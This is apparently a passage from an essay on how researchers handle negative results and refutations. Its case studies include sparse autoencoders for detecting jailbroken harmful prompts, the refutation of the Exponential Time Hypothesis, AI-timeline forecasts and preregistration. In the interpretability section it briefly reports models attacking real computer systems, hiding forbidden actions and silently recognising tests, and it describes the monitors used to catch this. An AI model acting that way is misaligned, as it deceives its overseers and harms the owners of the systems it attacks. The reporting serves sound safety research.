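*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) used most of the safeguards recommended in these audits. It compared reinforcement learning with the simpler method of fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, using a tuned baseline and three seeds. Reinforcement learning performed better, but the comparison covered only one artificial counting task and one version of the simpler method. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests why other studies have reached different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In its experiments, reinforcement learning added them only when the model had seen little of the task before and the training problems were just beyond what it could already do.

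Models have improved far too much for luck or weak baselines to explain. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. OpenThinker2, built on the same model, solved 53 and 41 per cent, and the best large models have since scored much higher. This progress is compatible with many published gains being false, because most audits compare methods that differ by a few points on the same small model. Larger models, better data and the few techniques that work can raise scores year after year, even if most other proposed improvements do nothing.

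## Case reports: an interpretability method, a refuted conjecture and AI forecasts

Auditors mostly test other people's claims, and their reports seldom cover what a method's inventors did next. Some researchers have published accounts of how they changed course. A team at Google DeepMind gave up most of its work on a tool for interpreting neural networks. A conjecture that complexity theorists had built on for 27 years was refuted. A group of forecasters moved its dates for advanced AI later and then earlier.

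### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Early attempts to interpret them by finding what makes each unit, or neuron, respond went badly. In 2023 Anthropic used a 14-point scale to rate how well a person could explain neurons in a small model, and the median neuron scored 0. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

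A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rebuilds each list of activations x from a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, and nearly all of the strengths f are zero for any given word. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × number of strengths that are not zero

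A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer patterns at a time. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent, and they hoped each one would stand for a single concept that a person could recognise. In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. Some people hoped to make models safe by accurately describing everything that goes on inside them.

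Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team therefore reasoned in 2025 that if SAEs worked well, they should already help with some practical task. They chose detecting harmful requests, and compared detectors built on a few meaningful SAE latents with a baseline linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. They expected the SAE-based detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because using only a few latents would give them less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

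Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A detector using a single latent could not even fit the training data. One using about twenty could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues first suspected the training of their SAEs, which had not included conversations with a chatbot. Retraining the SAEs on such conversations closed only about half the gap. Kuhn would expect scientists to blame an auxiliary assumption in this way, and Smith and colleagues went on to test theirs, as Popper would demand. The rest of the gap may have remained because harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, even inside the model, or because the SAEs had learned the right concepts badly or missed some. A linear probe trained on the SAE's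 reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE was losing some relevant information. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these faults were at work and admitted that they could not separate them.

They did not think the experiment alone justified a change of direction. But other groups had reported failures on other tasks at about the same time, including steering a model's behaviour and making it forget dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task on which they beat the baselines. Their reasoning is sound, because a fault peculiar to one task can't explain failures on several.

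In one of the parallel studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification problems, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each problem they picked the best of five ordinary methods, then checked whether adding SAE detectors to the choice improved the result. Adding them gave no consistent advantage, even in the difficult conditions where the researchers had expected one. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the paper, they describe how promising results kept disappearing once they looked for a stronger baseline. For example, the SAE detector beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of the problems when it used only the last word of a text and on 19.6 per cent when it used every word, but the second figure fell to 8.7 per cent when a baseline could use every word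 too. Because they had "really wanted SAEs to win", their negative result is better evidence than the same result from sceptics would be. It is not fully independent of the DeepMind result, however, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues also noted that other researchers had published few negative results about SAEs. If many groups had tried SAEs on practical tasks and not published the failures, the early enthusiasm would have rested partly on selective reporting.

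### What the critics of the test replied

Several people who commented on the two posts blamed the test instead of the SAEs. One pointed out that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled. An SAE is meant to find the concepts the model itself uses, and the model's nearest equivalent to "harmful intent" might differ slightly from the human definition. On this view, researchers should ask whether SAEs help predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. Another commenter argued that even a perfect SAE could lose in the comparison that Kantamneni and colleagues ran. The reply was that this might be true but would still make SAEs much less useful in practice.

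Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove a gender bias from a classifier, took a middle position. He accepted that anyone who had hoped SAEs would describe a model exhaustively should change their mind considerably. But he had expected only a rough understanding, and he thought that could still help where nobody can collect the labelled data that a probe needs. He also conceded that simply deleting certain words had since worked well on his example, which made him less confident that his technique would work on harder ones.

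The defenders named a test that could prove them right, so their replies were not ad hoc in Popper's sense. The more worrying sign was the number of new varieties of SAE, which by 2025 included Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Kuhn associated this kind of proliferation with crisis. Newer designs rebuilt the activations more accurately, but Kantamneni and Engels found no significant improvement on their practical problems. The DeepMind team had also tried a new penalty that discouraged latents from responding too often, and one reader complained that it had no principled basis. A member of the team replied that improvised training procedures have often worked surprisingly well in machine learning, as long as researchers measure what they care about. The reader agreed, but doubted that the existing measures of interpretability captured what researchers care about.

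*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to share that doubt. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for running many tests at once. The paper reviews work showing that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. A plausible description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the method has found something real.

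### From complete explanation to practical tools

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved over the past year from reverse-engineering networks to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on practical tasks. Anthropic followed a year later. Its team had long aimed to fully understand how networks work by splitting them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months.

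Lindsey says the team changed its priorities partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and partly because other work is more urgent. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Anthropic has also had to investigate several incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. A team could sensibly switch to more urgent work even if its original programme were going well, so the announcement is weaker evidence against complete explanation than it first appears.

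Both teams kept the broader belief that researchers can learn something useful from a network's activations. Anthropic also had a promising new tool by then. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description. With this tool, they found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not mention it. Lindsey says such tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

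The DeepMind team lost its enthusiasm for SAEs within about a year of making them a main goal, even though it had no replacement for their intended job. Kuhn would not expect scientists to abandon a paradigm that quickly or without a replacement, but the team gave up only one method, and linear probes already worked better on the task the team had tested. Lee Sharkey called the trouble a crisis, which fits the proliferation of SAE designs but not how quickly a leading group moved on.

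Cammarata has since challenged the premise behind SAEs too. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and much of the field misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to hide information about cars among neurons for dogs. It became the standard example, and Cammarata says it was the only one he ever saw. He now thinks nothing was hidden, because no later part of the network recovers the information about cars. When he retrained the model with ordinary design improvements, nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function when their positive and negative responses are counted separately.

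Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how broadly one defines a job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of the hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the fourth Gospel (John). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

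If these researchers are right, many people spent several years building tools to untangle networks that were less tangled than they thought. Like the chemists who weighed chlorine, Smith and colleagues would have overlooked the faulty assumption, since none of the explanations they listed for their negative result questioned superposition itself.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The DeepMind team had to judge how much an ambiguous result should count. In October 2026, complexity theorists, who study how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem, did not have this difficulty.

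Many of their results concern 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", holds. Trying every combination for n variables takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, needing about 2^(cn) steps or more for some constant c greater than 0. A stronger version, SETH, holds that as the clauses get longer, the number of steps the best possible algorithm needs comes arbitrarily close to 2^n.

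The hypothesis seemed reasonable because so many people had failed to find a fast algorithm. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, told students that after more than fifty years the best methods barely improved on brute force. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a blog post drafted two years before it appeared, gives much the same reason for believing two related conjectures. Its other reasons are personal opinion, and it calls it unfortunate that no theorem gives stronger support. Fifty years of failure was evidence, but weaker than it looked if most researchers had tried similar ideas, just as repeating a measurement on the same faulty balance adds little.

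On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had found an algorithm that refutes ETH. Apart from a much smaller factor, its running time is 2 raised to the power of

C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n),

where C is a constant. ETH requires the exponent to be at least c × n, so what matters is whether log log n ÷ √(log n) eventually falls below every positive constant. It does, though very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2^100, 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. Whatever positive values C and c have, the algorithm beats ETH's limit once n is large enough. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too.

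Newton's defenders could blame unseen matter for Mercury's orbit, but defenders of ETH had no comparable explanation available. ETH is the conjecture that no algorithm of a certain kind exists, and the refutation is such an algorithm with a proof that it works. The proof doesn't depend on instruments or background conditions, so the Duhem-Quine problem applies only to a possible mistake in the proof. OpenAI had also written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, which rules out such a mistake. People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the intended one. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker limit that is still enough to refute ETH.

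Anthropic published its own refutation the next day, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean proof. On 28 October, two days after the first refutation, the leading complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not checked the proof himself but that it was safe to regard the hypothesis as "toast". Two other researchers had by then posted simpler proofs. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis 27 years earlier, agreed to work with OpenAI to study its refutation.

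Theorists then had to decide what to do with the many results that had assumed ETH or SETH. One of these results concerns finding k people in a network of n who all know one another. Trying every group takes about n^k steps, and if ETH is true, no method can make the exponent grow more slowly than k. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. Fortnow stresses that it gives no reason to disbelieve the conclusion either, because a false premise can imply a true conclusion. He also notes that the new algorithm brings no improvement for famous problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

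Szeider also found that OpenAI's main algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. A version of ETH restricted to practical sizes could therefore still be true, but by Popper's rule it is a new hypothesis that needs its own evidence, because ETH was a claim about what happens as n grows without limit.

This is as close to Popper's ideal as any case in the history of science is likely to come. Theorists dropped the hypothesis quickly, without a rival to put in its place. But they lost little by doing so, because their methods and most of their other beliefs survived, including the belief that P and NP differ. A mathematical conjecture is also a poor guide to how people treat an empirical theory, since no experiment can refute a theory as conclusively as an algorithm refuted ETH.

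### Forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasts are much harder to refute. If someone gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2028 and it happens in 2030, that does not show they were wrong. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to make up for this by publishing detailed predictions and revising them openly.

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained in a podcast interview (AXRP *50*, 2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. By publication, they still considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Many readers missed the difference,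 and the group added a note about it in November 2025.

The table shows the main forecasts since then. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Forecast | Main evidence given |
|---|---|---|
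| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, with later medians | Trends, war games, expert feedback |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can do |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid 2028 (Kokotajlo), mid 2030 (Lifland) | A faster trend, new models, a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | How far AI speeds up engineers, and company revenue |
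| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (all authors) | An estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research |

In February 2026 the group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. Popper would have liked the exercise, since they had set out to write "concrete, falsifiable predictions" and then reported that the main ones had been too fast. They concluded that the same events would happen later, not that the scenario had been refuted, and people can check the later dates too.

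AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. The group relied mostly on measurements by METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR measures coding tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them, and estimates how long a task can be before AI fails too often. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the length an automated coder would have to manage, from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, since tripling takes 1.6 doublings. Others can check the measurements behind the new doubling time, but the second change depends on his judgement of one model.

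By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were saying in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what task length an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. They added two other methods, which barely changed the dates.

The largest revision followed a new estimate from METR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR put Anthropic's current progress at about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Dividing the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives a multiplier for AI alone of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the figure they use. This put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the original scenario. Until then, Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher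 before 2029.

The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's share between 1.2 and 2.4. Outsiders can't check most of the best evidence because Anthropic redacted it from METR's report. The forecasters acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. They had also found progress slower than the scenario on the measures they graded in February, so whether progress is ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it depends partly on the measure. Giving the speed-up more weight is reasonable, since the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development, but the argument then relies heavily on a single company's figure.

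The group changed only the dates and kept its basic picture, in which automated research leads to very rapid progress. That picture resembles a protected hard core in Lakatos's sense. But the revisions went in both directions, as they should if forecasters are responding to evidence. A forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

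The newer forecasts depend partly on how much AI speeds people up, and people can be badly wrong about this. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 real tasks. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In fact they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

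The result is now out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. In February 2026 METR reported a follow-up in which programmers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. The true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and left out of the study the tasks on which they expected it to help most. By November METR was estimating the large acceleration at Anthropic.

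The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed has not become outdated in the same way. They had just done the work and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, yet they still got the direction of the effect wrong. An engineer who now reports being three times as fast may be right, but the report alone is poor evidence. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to company researchers who expect AI to automate their own work soon, and METR's first trial suggests that this caution is justified.

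### The people who do not write

The people who wrote these three accounts all noticed contrary evidence and decided to say so in public. Researchers who saw the same evidence and carried on as before had much less reason to write about it, and those who quietly moved to another topic may have had none. The Loss-of-Confidence Project's survey also found that scientists seldom make such doubts public. The three accounts therefore can't show how often people change course or how long they usually take.

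The rewards for reporting negative results also differ. Smith and colleagues posted theirs on a forum, where an editor promoted the post partly because it was so candid. The DeepMind team also had other projects to turn to. A doctoral student who had spent three years on SAEs would have had more to lose from the same announcement, and a company that sold SAEs would have had even more to lose.

Authors also don't always know why they changed their minds. The DeepMind team may have responded to colleagues' opinions or the appeal of newer projects as well as to its own experiment, and nobody outside the team can tell how much each mattered. A better study would start by listing the groups working on SAEs in 2024, then record what each did over the next two years, whether or not they wrote about it.

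## Tests of remedies: preregistration, registered reports and rival teams

Scientists whose prediction fails can avoid admitting it by reporting another outcome that turned out better, leaving the study unpublished, or saying afterwards that the test was unfair. Reformers have proposed a remedy for each. Under preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data, which makes it harder to switch outcomes. For a registered report, a journal agrees, before anyone knows the result, to publish the study. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on a test and on which results would count against each theory.

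There is little good evidence on whether such rules work. In *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025) found 105 studies of reforms meant to make results easier to reproduce. Only five were randomised experiments, and only 15 measured reproducibility directly. The other 90 measured things that might improve it, such as whether researchers shared their data.

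### Heart trials before and after registration

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) pays for large trials of drugs and supplements that might prevent or treat heart disease. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 of them. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Before publication, all the later teams but none of the earlier ones had registered their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that requires researchers to name their main outcome in advance.

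Without registration, a team that measured heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure could present whichever had improved as its main outcome. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not name a main outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the later teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 (48 to 56 per cent) could have reported a benefit, depending on how many of the two successful trials are among the twelve. That is close to the earlier rate.

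This is suggestive, but all the earlier trials were unregistered and all the later ones were registered, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin examined several other explanations. Later trials were no less likely to use a placebo (64 per cent, compared with 60 per cent), so tougher comparisons do not explain the fall. They also doubted that researchers had run out of good drugs, because regulators had already approved the treatments in these trials. This argument is less convincing, because the earlier trials included aspirin, beta-blockers and basic treatment for high blood pressure, while many later ones tested vitamins, hormones or more intensive treatment in patients who were already getting better care. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started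 most of the earlier ones.

Deaths provide a partial check, since teams have less freedom in how they count them. When Kaplan and Irvin pooled the trials, they found no significant effect on total deaths in either period. The earlier treatments were therefore not clearly saving more lives, which fits the idea that teams had been choosing favourable outcomes, though many early trials were too small to detect a change in deaths. Disappointing results are also common in other very large trials. Of the 120 such trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57 to 8 per cent, but Kaplan and Irvin were right not to claim that it caused all of it.

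### Preregistration in psychology

Psychologists mostly preregister by choice. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered studies that had earned a prize or badge with unregistered studies on similar topics from the same year. They expected the preregistered studies to have a smaller share of positive results, but the average was 69 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 participants, compared with 116) and more often included a calculation of how many participants were needed (55 per cent, compared with 23 per cent).

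These figures are weaker evidence against preregistration than they look, because the two shares measure slightly different things. For each preregistered study, van den Akker and colleagues counted one result per registered hypothesis. The other studies had no registered hypotheses, so the team counted nearly every result in the paper, including minor ones that may be positive less often. Researchers who choose to preregister may also already be more careful, which would bias the comparison in an unknown direction.

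### Accepting papers before the results exist

Registered reports also address the problem of studies going unpublished. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the format, which the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013 and more than 300 journals have since adopted. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data. If they approve it, the journal guarantees publication whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

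Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but in only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

The 96 per cent is suspicious even without the comparison. If a share t of the hypotheses is true, and a study of a true hypothesis has probability w of detecting it, then

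share of positive results = t × w + (1 − t) × 0.05,

where 0.05 is the usual rate of false alarms. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need a 96 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and psychologists often use samples far too small for that. The registered reports look more believable. If w is 0.9, a positive rate of 44 per cent means that about 46 per cent of the hypotheses were true.

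The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the format caused. Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and they may prefer it for ideas they doubt or for findings they want to check. Scheel and colleagues found their ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", and papers that use it may not be typical. They also counted partial support as positive. A randomised test would offer early acceptance to only half of a group of researchers with comparable plans.

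Accepting papers in advance does not seem to leave editors with dull or careless work. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes a study in which researchers rated registered reports and ordinary papers on 19 aspects of quality without knowing which was which. The registered reports did as well or better on all 19.

### A retracted success story

Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) published what looked like direct evidence that the reforms worked. Their *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, reported that new findings replicated well when researchers used rigorous practices such as preregistration and large samples. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director, Brian Nosek, was a co-author, promoted the paper in *The Reforms Are Working*. The result was welcome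 in a field where *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* has since put the replication rate at about half.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, prompted an investigation that lasted more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, the paper misstated what the project had been designed to test. The paper also said that the authors had preregistered their analyses, but they had not preregistered the ones behind the claim in the title. They had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had not reported everything.

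In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the investigation. She found that "original discoveries" sometimes meant the pilot studies and sometimes the larger studies that followed. The authors could credit rigorous practices for the high replication rate only if they had used them in both, but she could find preregistrations for only a handful of pilots. Bak-Coleman and Devezer added that even then, the design could not show that the practices had caused the high rate.

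The retraction doesn't settle whether these practices improve replicability, but it does show that a claim to have preregistered is worth little until somebody compares the paper with the plan. The original reviewers had asked about the pilots, yet the journal published the paper. Outsiders could later work out what was missing because much of the project's material was public, and this is a better argument for open records than the one in the paper. One commenter on Hullman's post pointed out that many published papers have similar faults and that journals almost never retract them.

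### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is located mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers in the Cogitate consortium, which published its results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

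The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in 34 people with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. The theorists helped write the predictions and the criteria for failure, but the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

Suppose a face stays on the screen for 1.5 seconds. IIT predicts that activity at the back of the brain will last as long as the face does. GNWT predicts a burst in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears, then quiet, then another burst when the face disappears and the person becomes aware of a blank screen. The table lists this prediction and the two others.

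| | IIT predicted | Result | GNWT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | At the back; prefrontal signals add nothing | Held | In the prefrontal cortex too | Held for the kind of image, but mostly not for the way a face was turned |
| How it keeps the image in mind | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Held for the kind of image, but not for the way a face was turned | Prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Only the first burst occurred |
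| Which areas work in step | Lasting synchrony between areas at the back | Failed | Brief synchrony between prefrontal and visual areas | Failed on the agreed measure, but held on an exploratory one |

The missing second burst is the hardest failure to explain away. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although many responded strongly when an image appeared. Ten electrodes in visual areas responded both when the image appeared and when it disappeared, so the method could detect such a pattern. IIT's supporters can explain the missing synchrony somewhat more easily, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But the magnetic recordings, which did not depend on where surgeons had placed electrodes, did not show it either.

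Neither side gave up its theory. The consortium invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, and the paper's supplement contains each side's interpretation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of GNWT have also published their own reading of the data. In February 2026, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who defend IIT, and Lionel Naccache, who defends GNWT, co-authored a plan for a further joint test in monkeys and mice (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

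Their persistence is reasonable by Lakatos's standards, which the consortium had explicitly adopted. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that all three predictions were new but peripheral, because deriving a claim about particular neurons from either theory takes many extra assumptions. Ferrante and colleagues had warned that a theorist could change the proposed brain areas and keep the mathematical core. Their persistence would not have surprised Kuhn, since both theories did badly and neither gave the other's supporters much reason to switch.

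The collaboration made the failures public and hard to blame on poor equipment. But the two sides had not agreed what they would give up if their predictions failed, or how to combine a success on one measure with a failure on another. A newer project addresses the second problem. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) says that its consortium, Intrepid, will weigh the results using a Bayesian scheme set out beforehand.

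### Negative results and refutations in machine learning

Machine learning researchers get little credit for showing that a method does not work, even though audits have found many weak baselines. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, call for conferences to publish more studies in which a new method fails to beat existing ones. They argue that without such studies, groups waste money repeating one another's failures, and that someone else might fix an interesting idea that did poorly in its first comparison. An online journal for such results has seen little activity in recent years. Workshops have lasted longer, and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP was still inviting papers in 2026, including ones that expose faulty scoring methods.

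A failed new method disappoints mainly its inventors, but refuting someone else's published result is more awkward. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the field has no proper place for refutations. Conferences can't force authors to withdraw a paper, and most have no way to attach a correction, so critics turn to social media or say nothing. One researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten only a badly tuned baseline, but he never wrote up the finding because he thought the field would not value the paper. A critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network) has had 2 per cent as many citations as the original.

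Schaeffer and colleagues propose a track at the main conferences where reviewers would judge critiques as carefully as new methods and the criticised authors would take part in the review. They suggest starting with a pilot. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, as they admit, and they wrote the critique in several of their examples. Their involvement doesn't make the examples wrong, but a track would need editors who were less involved in such disputes.

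The nearest thing to a trial is a change at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The organisers announced in *A choice of contribution types* (NeurIPS, 2026) that authors submitting to the main track could label a paper "Negative Results" if its main contribution was understanding a negative result. They set a high bar for significance and originality. This is sensible, since people learn nothing from most failed methods, but it could also exclude a plain and useful report that a popular method doesn't work. The label also doesn't link a critique to the paper it criticises. To find out whether the label helps, the organisers could repeat Mahoney's 1977 experiment by sending reviewers the same study with either a winning or a losing result.

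### Automating the tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that uses language models to test hypotheses. One agent designs a test and another writes the code to run it on existing data. The system repeats this until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit on the number of tests.

Like a psychologist who tries several analyses, a system that runs many tests is likely to get a false alarm sooner or later. POPPER avoids this by turning each p-value, p, into a multiplier:

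e = 0.5 ÷ √p

The system multiplies these values together and accepts the hypothesis only if the product reaches 10. When there is no real effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average value of e is 1. The expected product therefore stays at 1 however many tests the system runs, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten.

The table follows a real example, the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal.

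| Test | p-value | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as the pathway's genes? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's? | No result | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with differences in related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

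Huang and colleagues give the final total as 30.78, which implies that the test without a result counted as a p-value of 1.

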